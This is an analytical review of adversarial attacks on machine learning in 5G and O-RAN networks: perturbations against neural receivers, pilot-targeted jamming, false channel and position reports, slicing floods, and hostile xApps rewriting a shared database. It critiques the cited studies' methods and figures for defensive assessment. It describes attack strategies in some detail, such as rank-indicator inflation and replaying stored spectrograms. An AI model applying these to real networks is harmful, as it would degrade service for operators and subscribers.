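Researchers have also made equal-power comparisons on autoencoders, which use neural networks at both ends of the link. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, simulated an autoencoder that sends 4 bits in 7 uses of the channel. A universal perturbation they built from ten random messages raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude and did more harm than Gaussian noise of the same power. They also designed perturbations on one autoencoder, kept those that still worked after random time shifts, and found that these did more harm than noise to another autoencoder with a different architecture.

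The classical system in their comparison used binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), which sends each bit as one of two opposite phases, with a Hamming code. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the autoencoder. At −6 dB, the perturbation harmed the classical system about as much as the noise did, and under noise it made fewer errors than the autoencoder. But Sadeghi and Larsson had designed the perturbation for an autoencoder, so the result shows only that the perturbation didn't transfer to the classical system. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) uses the same classical benchmark, also finds the autoencoder more fragile, and proposes a form of robust training to address this.

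Later attacks are stronger, at least in simulation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack*, trained a generator that did more damage than three earlier crafted attacks, while Gaussian noise did the least. The ranking was the same on a plain noisy channel, a fading channel and a model of a high-speed railway. The size of the effect is harder to establish because, for the same signal and perturbation power, the paper gives the increase in block errors as 22 dB (a factor of about 160) in one place and 119.7% in another. The paper also measures the perturbation against the background noise instead of the signal. At the main test point, the perturbation and the noise had equal power and the signal was 8 dB stronger, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio was −8 dB. According to the abstract, the attack needs no information about the target, but training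 the generator requires the original message bits and the decoder's output.

The clearest figures come from *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, published in November 2026. Its white-box attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most damaging perturbations over up to 250 generations. At −2 dB, the attack caused errors in about 20% of blocks, compared with 0.9% for Gaussian noise. At −6 dB, against a smaller autoencoder, the error rates were about 0.1% and 0.001%. The attack did more harm than noise at both power levels, but most blocks still arrived without errors.

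A perturbation designed on one network also raised the block error rate of four others from about 2.5% to between 7% and 9%. The black-box version still caused additional errors in simulated fading and with timing and frequency errors, though fewer where path loss was severe. The table of black-box results compares crafted attacks only with one another, so it doesn't show how much more harm they did than noise. 5G doesn't use autoencoders, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

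### Conventional receivers and jamming aimed at pilots

Keeping a conventional decoder seems to help. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) compared two neural decoders with two conventional ones on a short LDPC code. With a strong signal, perturbations designed for one neural decoder raised its failure rate from one block in 11,000 to one in 17, while random noise of the same size raised it only to one in 3,600. The same perturbations raised the other neural decoder's failure rate from one in 17,000 to one in 55. The better conventional decoder's rate rose only from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000.

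Two problems weaken this comparison. The researchers never designed a perturbation for the conventional decoders. If they had tried standard gradient methods, gradient masking might have made those decoders look more robust than they were. The stated size of the perturbations is also doubtful. The paper gives it as a thousandth of the signal's energy. Random noise that weak should have raised the background noise in these tests by about half a per cent, yet in one test it increased a neural decoder's errors fivefold.

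A crafted signal can also exploit a receiver without a neural network. Suppose a phone sends bits as $+1$ and $-1$, and an attacker adds $+1.1$ or $-1.1$ at random, exactly in phase. With no other noise, the receiver gets half the bits wrong. Gaussian noise of the same power flips only about 10%, because half of its power arrives at right angles to the signal and some of the rest is too weak to flip a bit. If the attacker's phase is random, the crafted signal flips only about 14%.

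*On Jamming Against Wireless Networks* (2015) similarly found that, without fading, a BPSK jammer was more effective than Gaussian noise against a BPSK signal, but the advantage disappeared when the jammer didn't know its own fading channel. *Adversarial Jamming for a More Effective Constellation Attack* (Xie, Ji and colleagues, 2022) used the idea of adversarial examples to optimise a jamming waveform against quadrature amplitude modulation, which 5G uses. The best waveform matched the step in amplitude and phase between neighbouring constellation points, and on hardware it caused significantly more bit errors than the other methods tested.

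An attacker can gain a large advantage even with random noise, by choosing when to send it. *PyJama* (Ulbricht, Marti and colleagues, 2024) simulated a conventional 5G-like base station with 16 antennas. The jammer sent only Gaussian noise, but the study used gradient descent to learn how to divide the jammer's power among the 14 OFDM symbols. With four phones and a jammer as strong as the average phone, evenly spread noise caused errors in about 7% of blocks, while the learned division caused errors in up to 90%. In tests without error correction, a jammer with a learned division did more damage than one that spread a hundred times as much power evenly.

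When only one phone was transmitting, the jammer put most of its power on the pilots. The receiver estimates the channel from the pilots and uses that estimate to interpret all the data that follow, so one corrupted pilot can spoil many otherwise correct symbols. Attacking the data worked better when there were many phones, each sending its own pilot. *5G NR Jamming, Spoofing, and Sniffing* (2018) identified pilots as jamming targets and noted that a jammer can hit some of them without synchronising to the cell.

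Pilots also complicate the result for neural receivers. Saini and colleagues found that their most transferable perturbations concentrated on the symbols that carry pilots, whose positions don't change with the channel. But they compared those perturbations only with noise spread over the whole grid. If two of the 14 symbols carry pilots, noise sent only during those two is seven times as strong for the same total power, a gain of 8.5 dB, which equals the advantage they measured. The match may be a coincidence, but without a test of noise aimed at the pilots, nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the perturbation's shape and how much from its timing. They also didn't test a conventional receiver under the same conditions.

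A base station with several antennas can estimate the direction of interference and cancel whatever arrives from there, regardless of the waveform the attacker chose. *A 0.32 mm² 100 Mb/s 223 mW ASIC in 22FDX* (2025) describes a chip that does this while estimating the channel and detecting the data. Against four types of jammer, each a thousand times stronger than the signal, the chip kept bit errors below 1% when background noise was low, while a conventional receiver never got below 10%. But in one of Ulbricht and colleagues' simulations, where the receiver measured the interference during scheduled silences, the jammer learned to stop transmitting during them. A perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power would also be much harder to locate than a jammer with a thousand times the signal's power.

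## Can user devices mislead the network through their traffic and reports?

An attacker who misleads the network through a phone's own traffic and reports needs only an ordinary subscription and doesn't have to align a signal with anyone else's. The base station decodes the phone's data and passes them on as it would any other customer's. To find out how much damage this could do, Apruzzese and colleagues ran six case studies in which they rebuilt machine learning systems that other researchers had proposed for 5G. They tested each against their myopic attacker, who controls only their own devices and never sees the model's output. They trained the models on public datasets, then altered the stored data in ways such an attacker could have caused.

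| Task | Data | Model | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slicing by type of traffic | CTU13: real campus traffic, 5.5 million flows | Random forest | Length of packets from six devices | Slight effect on three devices, strong effect on three |
| 2. Channel quality from other measurements | ElasticMon: synthetic, 27,000 samples | Random forest | Reported signal strength, packets or bytes | False signal strengths do clear damage; extra packets or extra bytes alone do none |
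| 3. Channel quality from past reports | Irish 5G: real operator data, 2,400 samples | Recurrent neural network | One quality report a minute | Ten false reports disturb later predictions |
| 4. Modulation recognition | RadioML: synthetic, 120,000 signals | Random forest and deep neural network | 25 to 100 of 256 signal values | Both models fail if the changes are large |
| 5. Power allocation | PA-mMIMO: synthetic, 335,000 samples | Deep neural network | Position of one or two devices | The attacker gains about 3%; others in the cell lose 3% to 20% |
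| 6. Slicing by service needs | DeepSlice: synthetic, 63,000 samples | Deep neural network | Day and hour | No attempt succeeds |

The paper concludes that five of the six systems "can be broken", meaning that a model's predictions, or the power it allocated, got worse. The researchers ran all six experiments on a single computer, without a network. Some of the press took "broken" literally. TechTarget's *5G networks vulnerable to adversarial ML attacks* reported that "the network was taken down" in five of six lab experiments, and SoS-VO's digest of that article, *5G Networks Vulnerable to Adversarial ML Attacks*, repeated the mistake. TechTarget also quotes Apruzzese as saying that the attack only requires junk data in the packets. That describes the first case study, but in the second, extra bytes alone had no effect.

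### Padding packets to change a slice

The first model distinguishes active use, such as browsing, from background traffic, such as automatic update checks, so that the operator can give active connections a better slice. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and uses 13 features of each flow record.

To imitate the attacker, the researchers added up to 300 random bytes to each packet that six chosen devices had sent in the original recordings. They then converted the recordings into flow records with the same software as before. The altered records therefore include the side effects of real padding, such as changed durations, as well as the higher byte counts.

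The classifier became slightly worse at labelling traffic from three of the devices and much worse for the other three. An attacker who can't see the classifier's output doesn't know which devices have an effect, but can cheaply add more devices. The paper describes the six devices as about 5% of the hosts on the network, but its appendix mentions almost 300 hosts, which would make them about 2%.

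If the model mistakes browsing for background traffic, the attacker's own connection suffers. The opposite mistake could take capacity from other customers. Apruzzese and colleagues expect such errors to affect the whole network, because the operator allocates resources according to the labels, but they measured only the labels, not the effects on the network. The traffic also came from a university campus in 2013, not from phones. Over 95% of it was background traffic, so the model's 99% accuracy overstates how well it identified active connections, for which its F1 score was 0.81.

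The same padding can also poison the model if the operator retrains it on customers' traffic. The researchers replaced between 25% and 90% of the six devices' training records with altered ones, or 1% to 5% of all the training data. When they replaced at least half of these records, the model got worse at labelling everyone's traffic. The attack assumes that the operator trusts all subscriber traffic, whereas Zolotukhin and colleagues expect poisoning to require a serious flaw.

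The case study used distillation as a defence, but it did not stop the attacks. Distillation trains a second model on the first model's outputs to try to make its decisions less sensitive to small changes in the input. The paper reports that distillation slightly improved accuracy without an attack, but the ratio it gives would put accuracy above 100%, so the figure probably refers to another measure.

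The sixth model also assigns slices, but based on the requirements of the service instead of the traffic. Its eight inputs include the permitted delay, the permitted packet loss and whether the service has a guaranteed data rate. The researchers assumed that an outsider could influence only two of the eight, the day and hour of the connection. None of the combinations of day and hour they tried fooled the model.

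Apruzzese and colleagues call this system secure by design against outsiders. An insider could reduce its accuracy with even small changes to the permitted delay, while changes to the permitted packet loss had no effect. Adversarial training gave little protection against the insider, and removing both features cut accuracy from 100% to about 67% even without an attack.

The system's resistance to outsiders also depends on the source of its other inputs, which include the device category and the type of use. Phones normally report their own capabilities when they connect. If the operator relied on such reports, a subscriber could try to get a different slice by misdescribing the device. The researchers did not test this.

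### Flooding a slicing controller with fake requests

An attacker can also compete for capacity openly by requesting it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi and Sagduyu (2021) simulated a base station with 11 blocks of spectrum to distribute. Each request specifies how many blocks it needs and has a priority from 1 to 5. The controller decides which requests to accept using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each possible action. For each request it serves, it receives a reward equal to the request's priority.

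In a simulation of 10,000 time slots, or 2.3 seconds of network time, three honest users and the attacker each made one request every two slots on average. The attacker always claimed the highest priority and used Q-learning to decide how many blocks to request, since asking for too many would probably fail and asking for too few would leave room for other users. Over the last 1,000 slots, the controller scored 523 points from honest requests, compared with 1,783 without an attack. Its total score rose to 2,593 because the fake requests also earned points, so an operator who monitored only the total would have seen an improvement.

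Most of this damage required no learning by the attacker. Always asking for a single block at the highest priority reduced the honest score to 614, achieving 93% of the learned attack's reduction. Asking for random numbers of blocks reduced it only to 1,630.

It also made little difference whether the controller used learning:

| How the controller chooses requests | Honest score without attack | Honest score under attack | Reduction |
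|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,783 | 523 | 71% |
| Best score at the moment | 1,422 | 653 | 54% |
| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 70% |
| Random choice | 1,318 | 483 | 63% |

The flood mainly exploits limited capacity rather than mistakes by a trained model. The one sign of a weakness specific to learning is that, under attack, the Q-learning controller earned less from honest requests than the controller that considered only the current moment. Shi and Sagduyu explain that the Q-learning controller tends to refuse low-priority requests while it waits for better ones, and the attacker keeps sending requests with the highest priority.

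The damage therefore depends on who sets the priority. When the attacker spread its requests evenly across all five priorities, the honest users' score fell to 1,161, about half as much damage. An operator could impose a similar limit by tying priority to the customer's subscription instead of accepting the device's request. Adding honest users weakened the attack only slowly, and with 50 of them, the attacker still reduced their score by 46%.

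An attacker with a jammer can interfere with what the controller learns. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who jams selected blocks so that requests fail and the controller's score drops. The controller learns from this misleading score, and its performance did not recover after the jamming stopped. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) takes the same approach, because a radio attacker can't reach the controller's inputs, which stay inside the base station. In that study, however, the controller gradually recovered after the attack ended, so the damage does not always last. Both attacks are closer to poisoning than to adversarial examples.

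### False reports of channel quality

The second and third case studies concern models that predict the Channel Quality Indicator, which the base station uses to decide how to transmit to a phone. The second model infers it from 16 other measurements, including the strength of the base station's signal, which the phone measures and reports.

Without an attack, the model was 95% accurate. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers replaced the reported signal strength with random values from elsewhere in the dataset. Increasing only the packets or only the bytes had no effect, even by ten standard deviations. Increasing both lowered accuracy somewhat, but small increases lowered it more than large ones. Part of the reason may be that a random forest compares inputs with fixed thresholds, so increasing a value already above the highest threshold changes nothing.

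Two defences, adversarial training and feature removal, stopped these attacks. For adversarial training, the researchers altered 5% of the training data as the attacker would and retrained the model with the altered samples included. For feature removal, they retrained it without the features that the attack affected. Each defence lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but both tests assumed that the defender had correctly predicted what the attacker would change. With feature removal, the model predicted channel quality about as well without the reported signal strength, which suggests that this feature was unnecessary in the first place.

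The third model predicts the next quality report from the previous 30, which arrive once per second. It is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences, and it keeps updating as new reports arrive. This is the only case study with data from an operator's 5G network. The data consist of two recordings, one from a stationary phone downloading data and the other from a phone streaming in a moving car. The researchers trained a model on the first ten minutes of each recording and attacked it during the next ten.

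The attacker sent one false report a minute. In one version of the attack, the reported value was always zero, the lowest possible, and in the other it was within three points of the true value. Both versions increased the model's cumulative error, and the zeros increased it much more. Ten false reports out of 600 can do this because each one stays among the model's inputs for the next 30 predictions. They therefore affect 300 predictions, half the total, and the model also learns from them as it updates.

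This result provides little evidence about harm to other customers, because each recording had its own model and the phone disturbed only the predictions about its own connection. The researchers did not test a defence because they saw no obvious way to protect a constantly updating model without reducing its normal accuracy. A simple filter might ignore a single zero between two ordinary values, but would be less likely to catch reports that are only slightly wrong.

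False reports can also mislead a conventional algorithm. A proportional-fair scheduler divides the data rate each phone could receive now by its recent average rate, and serves the phone with the highest ratio. Suppose two phones have both averaged 10 megabits per second. If one truthfully reports conditions that allow 10 and the other falsely reports conditions that allow 20, the scheduler serves the second phone first. *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* (2026) presents an attack on this type of scheduler. The attacking device exaggerates its rank indicator, which tells the base station how many parallel data streams it can receive, and this leaves other users short of radio resources.

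### Random changes to a signal

In the fourth case study, the attacker alters the radio signal itself but can't tailor the changes to the model. The researchers changed 25, 50 or 100 of the 256 values that describe each signal. They usually chose the values at random, except in one worst-case test that used the 25 most important for classification. The changes ranged from a tenth of a standard deviation to ten standard deviations.

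The random forest started with 82% accuracy and the deep neural network with 72%. The random forest was also more robust to attack, but the largest changes, which were far from subtle, defeated both. Adding one standard deviation to 100 of the 256 values produces a perturbation with roughly 40% of the signal's power, or −4 dB. Adding ten would raise that to almost 40 times the signal's power, unless the researchers' limits on acceptable values reduced it, and an attacker with that much power could jam the connection instead.

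The choice of signals also makes the result less relevant to 5G. The researchers kept six modulation schemes from the RadioML dataset and describe them as digital and relevant to 5G, but one is wideband FM, an analogue scheme used in radio broadcasting. They left out quadrature amplitude modulation, which 5G uses to send data quickly when the signal is good.

### False positions and power allocation

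The fifth model sets how much power four base stations use for 20 phones, based only on the phones' reported positions. The attacker guesses that a more distant phone will receive more power, so it reports a false position that is farther away. In the test, this raised the attacker's spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, by about 3%. The other phones in the cell lost 3% to 20%. When a second attacker in another cell did the same, efficiency also fell in the two cells without an attacker.

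The paper gives the range of false distances as 0 to 300 but doesn't give the unit. If the phone stayed within its cell, as the paper states, the unit can't be metres, because each cell is 250 metres square with its base station in the middle. It is therefore unclear how much the attacker had to falsify the distance.

Apruzzese and colleagues compare this result with an earlier attack on the same neural network, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021). That attacker could shift the reported positions of all 20 phones by a few centimetres. Apruzzese and colleagues report that this cut spectral efficiency by up to 60% for a white-box attacker and 20% for a black-box attacker. But the earlier paper measures how often the neural network allocates more power than a base station is allowed to transmit, not spectral efficiency,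 and neither figure appears in it.

Manoj and colleagues tested a white-box attack on two neural networks, one with about 7,000 parameters and one with about 202,000. Moving each phone's reported position by 28 centimetres in a calculated direction made the larger network exceed the limit in 85% of cases, compared with 9% for random moves of the same size.

The black-box attack used moves designed on the small network against the larger one. The results depended on the precoder, the method a base station uses to combine its antennas to direct signals to each phone. With the simpler precoder, moves of 57 centimetres succeeded in up to 59% of cases, compared with 22% for random moves. With a precoder that also reduces interference between phones, the calculated moves were no better than random ones. The attacker had the advantage of training on the same data as the target.

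Exceeding the power limit doesn't necessarily harm anyone or make the network fail, because the base station can scale the allocation down. Suppose a base station may transmit at most 500 milliwatts, and the neural network allocates 200, 150, 100, 100 and 50 to its five phones, a total of 600. The base station can multiply each amount by five sixths to bring the total down to 500. The phones may still receive the wrong shares.

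A follow-up, *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022), did measure spectral efficiency. The attack lowered the median total from about 50 to 45 bits per second per hertz, or about 10%. That is much less than the 60% loss that Apruzzese and colleagues attribute to the earlier attack, even though the attacker knew the model and could shift every phone by up to 71 centimetres. The 10% loss is also hard to compare with the 3% to 20% losses in the fifth case study, which are for individual phones in a single cell.

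In the follow-up, scaling the power down recovered only part of the loss, but combining it with adversarial training reduced the loss to about 1 bit per second per hertz. With the simpler precoder and moves of 42 centimetres, adversarial training also lowered the rate of impossible allocations from 48% to under 1.5% for the small network, and from 96% to at most 18% for the larger one. Manoj and colleagues saw no loss of performance when there was no attack.

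The false moves were kept well below the error of satellite positioning, typically a couple of metres, so that a base station wouldn't notice them. But this means ordinary positioning errors would cause trouble without any attacker, since random moves of just 57 centimetres make the larger network exceed its power limit in 22% of cases. An operator would need to fix this before using the model, and adversarial training might help. After this training, random moves caused no impossible allocations at any size tested, though the largest was only 42 centimetres.

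The attacker also needs to know where every phone is. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) explains that listening to unencrypted broadcasts reveals only a rough location. To locate phones within a cell, the attacker would have to impersonate part of the network and ask the phones for measurements, which the paper considers too complicated to be a reasonable basis for an attack.

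Universal perturbations, designed from 1,500 training examples, avoid the need to know the phones' current positions. They made the small network exceed its power limit in up to 60% of cases when the attacker knew the model and up to 40% when the attacker used a surrogate. But the attacker still has to change the reported positions of all 20 phones, and would need access to the operator's position data or a way to deceive every phone's satellite receiver. Either is far beyond an ordinary subscriber's abilities.

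Another possible defence cleans up the input before it reaches the model. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct original data from altered data. In the study's tests, it reduced the effect of several attacks without retraining the power allocator and outperformed earlier defences. It is better suited to small perturbations than to a phone that reports a plausible but false position elsewhere in the cell.

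### When the model answers correctly

In the fifth case study, the model responded correctly to the false position it received. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the attack as harmful even though its adversarial examples are unsuccessful. Making the model more accurate wouldn't help, because it would follow the false position more closely.

Machine learning still contributes to the problem because it changes the information the network relies on. Conventional power allocation uses measurements of the radio channel, whereas the neural network needs only users' positions, which Manoj and colleagues consider an advantage. A phone could distort the channel measurements by altering the pilots it transmits, but reporting a false position is easier. The neural network therefore saves the operator computation but requires it to trust its customers' devices more.

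The other case studies lack a comparison that would separate the two problems. The researchers never tested the false quality reports on a conventional predictor, such as an average of recent values, so it isn't clear whether the learned model was more vulnerable. Shi and Sagduyu did include conventional controllers in their flooding study, and one of them lost as large a share of its honest score as the learned one.

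Checking the reports would protect both kinds of system. *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (2025) notes that 5G procedures rely on devices to report honestly. It compares radio measurements with the network's own scheduling and configuration records to find devices that, for example, transmit too strongly or use resources the base station hasn't assigned to them. In every scenario it tested, malicious activity produced clear inconsistencies between the records.

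An operator could check positions in a similar way. A base station tells each phone how early to transmit so that signals from different distances arrive on time. At the narrowest frequency spacing in 5G, one step of this timing adjustment corresponds to about 78 metres. The adjustment could therefore expose a phone that reports a position on the wrong side of a large cell, but not one that is off by a few centimetres. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that attackers can defeat some location checks, and that the extra work could cancel out the benefit of using machine learning.

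## Can attackers reach the machine learning applications of open radio access networks?

A network can check a phone's reports against its own measurements, but this check fails if someone alters the measurements after the network stores them. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), applications from several companies may share one database of measurements. In laboratory tests, a hostile application that could write to this database made another application's model give wrong outputs for nearly every input. Getting a hostile application into an operator's controller, with permission to write to the database, is much harder than fooling the model.

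### From the antenna to the application

*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) traces the data used by an xApp that detects jamming. The base station keeps recent I/Q samples in a buffer. The near-real-time controller requests the last 10 milliseconds of samples, about 614 kilobytes, over the E2 interface. A processing service converts the samples into a spectrogram, an image of the signal's strength by time and frequency, and stores it in the shared database. The xApp fetches the newest spectrogram, checks it for interference, and passes the result to a policy controller, which instructs the base station.

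Applications use the database through an interface called the Shared Data Layer, which lets them read, write and modify records. A hostile xApp reads the stored spectrogram, adds a perturbation and writes the result back before the other xApp fetches it. In the testbed experiments of this kind, the phone and the jammer transmit over the air, but the perturbation only changes stored numbers. The attacker therefore doesn't have to deal with the phase, timing and path loss that make radio attacks difficult.

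Not every O-RAN network would have spectrograms to alter. Under split 7.2x, the division of the base station that Chiejina and colleagues associate with the O-RAN Alliance, the radio unit does the lowest-level signal processing and the controller receives mainly performance measurements, such as throughput and block errors. Raw samples are available under another division, split 8. The researchers tested both spectrograms and performance measurements, but the spectrogram results apply only where the operator exposes raw samples.

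Measurements for rApps take a slower path. The base station sends them over a management interface, O1, to the operator's management system, which passes them to rApps over R1. Gajjar and colleagues point out that an rApp may legitimately clean and combine measurements for other rApps. A hostile rApp in that role can alter their inputs without exploiting any misconfiguration.

Attackers can also falsify data before it reaches either controller. According to *Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025), even an authenticated radio unit can falsify the measurements that xApps and rApps rely on. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues, 2025) mentions an attack in which an operator sharing a network manipulates its cell's measurements so that a traffic-steering xApp gives it an unfair share of resources.

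### The controls and how they would have to fail

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) sets out the O-RAN Alliance's rules for the controllers. ETSI published version 9, and by February 2026 the Alliance had reached version 14. The table lists the main controls and what a hostile application would need to get past them.

| Control | What it establishes | What the attack presupposes |
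|---|---|---|
| The vendor signs the application and the management system checks the signature | Nobody changed the software after signing | A hostile vendor, or malicious code added before signing |
| Each xApp has a certificate containing its identity | Which application is making a request | The hostile application has a valid certificate of its own |
| The controller authenticates and authorises access to the database | The application has permission to use the data | The permission includes writing to another application's input |
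| The controller checks data arriving over E2 | Values are in range and don't arrive too fast | The attacker changes the data after the check |

A signature identifies the supplier but doesn't show what the code will do. Gajjar and colleagues cite a US government review that found that checks before installation often miss dormant code and backdoors. They also note that most controllers don't monitor an application's behaviour once it is running. Operators may eventually get xApps from something like a mobile app store, and malicious phone apps regularly pass existing stores' checks.

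Write permission is the most important of these conditions. Role-based access control gives each application only the permissions that its role requires, so an operator could let the processing service write spectrograms and restrict every other application to reading them. The attack would then fail even if the model was fragile. ETSI's guideline is that an xApp should have the permissions it needs "and no more". The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) reports that it strengthened its least-privilege requirements during 2025, but that the specifications for supply-chain protection were still incomplete.

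Software may lag behind the specifications. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes that a malicious xApp can read and write to the database, and cites the Alliance's own security group on the lack of robust authentication and authorisation for databases. In its scenario, the xApp replaces letters in stored signalling messages with lookalikes from other alphabets to confuse a model that searches the messages for anomalies.

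Encrypting E2 wouldn't stop these attacks, because the hostile xApp sits at the end of the encrypted link. Encryption also adds 57 bytes to each packet and some delay, according to *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026). The same paper describes an attack that exploits the controller to divert users' traffic to a dead end, and an attacker with that kind of control doesn't need to fool a model.

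### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported what they called the first demonstration of an adversarial attack through the shared database. Their xApp sorted signals into types of interference, and the base station responded by switching to a more robust modulation or changing frequency. They ran real controller software in a laboratory, but simulated the base station and its 5G signals in Matlab and used a small web server in place of the database.

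The hostile xApp had complete knowledge of the model. On the simulated signals, the classifier was 99.9% accurate without an attack and always wrong under projected gradient descent, with changes of 4% per pixel. The one-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy only to the level of random guessing. In the simulation, the base station then responded to interference that wasn't there, which reduced the network's capacity and caused more bits to be lost.

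Chiejina and colleagues replaced the simulated base station with software-defined radios, one each for the base station, the phone and the jammer. They call this an LTE/5G testbed, but the radios ran 4G software and the spectrograms came from LTE signals at 2.56 GHz. The experiment therefore tests the O-RAN controller with a live 4G radio link, not a 5G one.

The team built two versions of the jamming detector. A convolutional network classified spectrograms, and a smaller network classified four measurements: signal quality, throughput, block errors and the modulation and coding scheme. At a perturbation size of 0.1, the attacks reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 98% to 0% and the smaller network's from 97.9% to 3.7%.

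An accuracy of 0% is surprising for an attack that aims to hide a jammer. If half the test signals contain jamming and the detector calls every signal clean, it is still right half the time. For accuracy to reach zero, the attack must have altered the clean signals too, or the test must have included only jammed ones. The share of jammed signals that the detector misses would be a more useful measure.

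In the network test, the phone transmitted for 180 seconds and the jammer was active for the last 90. When the detector worked, it signaled the base station to adapt its modulation to the interference. Under attack, it reported no interference and the base station kept a fixed, fast modulation, so throughput fell and block errors rose. The one-step attack did slightly more damage than the five-step one, probably because it altered more records before the detector read them.

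The attacker therefore needs a radio jammer as well as a hostile xApp, and the perturbation only prevents the network from responding to the jamming. The size of the loss also depends on an unusual default in the testbed, where the base station waits for an xApp before adapting its modulation to the quality of the signal. One that adapted on its own, as base stations ordinarily do, would have lost less when the detector failed.

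### Copying a model that the attacker can't inspect

Both studies assumed a white-box attacker. Chiejina and colleagues call this practical because O-RAN is open, but a vendor can use open interfaces without publishing its model. In December 2025, Gajjar and colleagues dropped the assumption by training a surrogate on the target's inputs and the labels it returned for them.

They recorded the jamming detector's decisions on 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with jamming. Collecting that many would take about 25 minutes at one every half second. They then trained several types of neural network to predict the decisions from the spectrograms, stopped training each when it no longer improved, and kept the one that best matched the detector on spectrograms held back from training. The 3,000 spectrograms appear to be the entire dataset, including those used to train the detector. A real attacker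 wouldn't have the detector's training data and would have to wait for jamming to occur, or cause it.

The attacker uses the surrogate to compute either a separate perturbation for each spectrogram, in a single step with the fast gradient sign method, or one universal perturbation for all of them. The table gives the target's accuracy under each type of perturbation. Perturbation size is the largest permitted change to a pixel, as a fraction of its brightness range.

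| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Single-step, size 0.1 | Universal, size 0.1 | Single-step, size 0.3 | Universal, size 0.3 | Single-step, size 0.5 | Universal, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as target | 98.9% | 0.220 | 0.902 | 0.030 | 0.603 | 0.017 | 0.358 |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 0.872 | 0.988 | 0.398 | 0.745 | 0.221 | 0.373 |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 0.707 | 0.963 | 0.364 | 0.895 | 0.258 | 0.764 |
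| MobileNet | 82.8% | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.489 | 0.847 | 0.382 | 0.598 |
| One layer | 62.3% | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.568 | 0.898 | 0.472 | 0.720 |

At the same size limit, the universal perturbation is weaker in every case. With the DenseNet surrogate and a size of 0.1, it leaves the detector 98.8% accurate. Even at 0.3, the detector is right about three quarters of the time, compared with 39.8% for single-step perturbations. At a size of 5%, slightly more than universal perturbations for images needed, the DenseNet perturbation leaves this detector 99.4% accurate.

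Gajjar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that universal perturbations are better for all the cloned designs. They compare attacks by the average change instead of the maximum, because a universal perturbation changes most pixels by much less than the limit. On that basis, they compare universal perturbations of size 0.5 with single-step ones of size 0.2. Accuracy averaged over the four cloned designs is 3.9 percentage points lower with the universal perturbations. For ResNet, however, the single-step perturbation lowers accuracy to 0.503, and the universal one lowers it only to 0.764.

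The measure is also unclear. The paper defines the average change as the length of the whole perturbation vector. A spectrogram here has 49,152 values, so changing each by 0.1 would give a length of about 22, but the table gives 0.100. The table's figures must therefore be averages per value. Its rows can still be compared with each other, but not with the corresponding figures for the rApp, which are too large to be averages per value.

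How often a surrogate agrees with the target does not reliably predict how well its perturbations transfer. ResNet matched the target's decisions far more often than MobileNet did, yet its universal perturbation of size 0.5 did much less harm than MobileNet's. An attacker who follows the published procedure and picks the surrogate that agrees most with the target may therefore not pick the most damaging one.

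The comparison also omits a simpler attack. An xApp that can overwrite a spectrogram could replace it with a clean one saved a minute earlier. This would require no surrogate model or gradient, keep the values in range, and fool a conventional detector too. A perturbation would be worth the effort only if the network checked for replayed or implausible records, and none of the three studies of interference detectors tests its perturbations against such a check. Without that check, the experiments demonstrate a weakness in the database's permissions at least as much as in the model.

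### Ten milliseconds to one second

An attacker has to finish within the near-real-time controller's control loop, which takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Chiejina and colleagues measured how long each step takes.

| Step | Spectrograms | Performance measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272 ms | 52.4 ms |
| Forward data for processing | 133 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Process and store | 97 ms | 1.1 ms |
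| Run the model | 44 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Send the decision | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Total | 546 ms | 55.8 ms |

The hostile xApp can act only after the data reach the database and before the model reads them. Gajjar and colleagues found that a single-step perturbation took 1.4 seconds to compute with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet. The attacker would miss 64.5% of spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet. These figures imply that a new spectrogram arrives every half second. Multi-step methods were slower. A universal perturbation only has to be added to each spectrogram, so the attacker can alter all of them in time.

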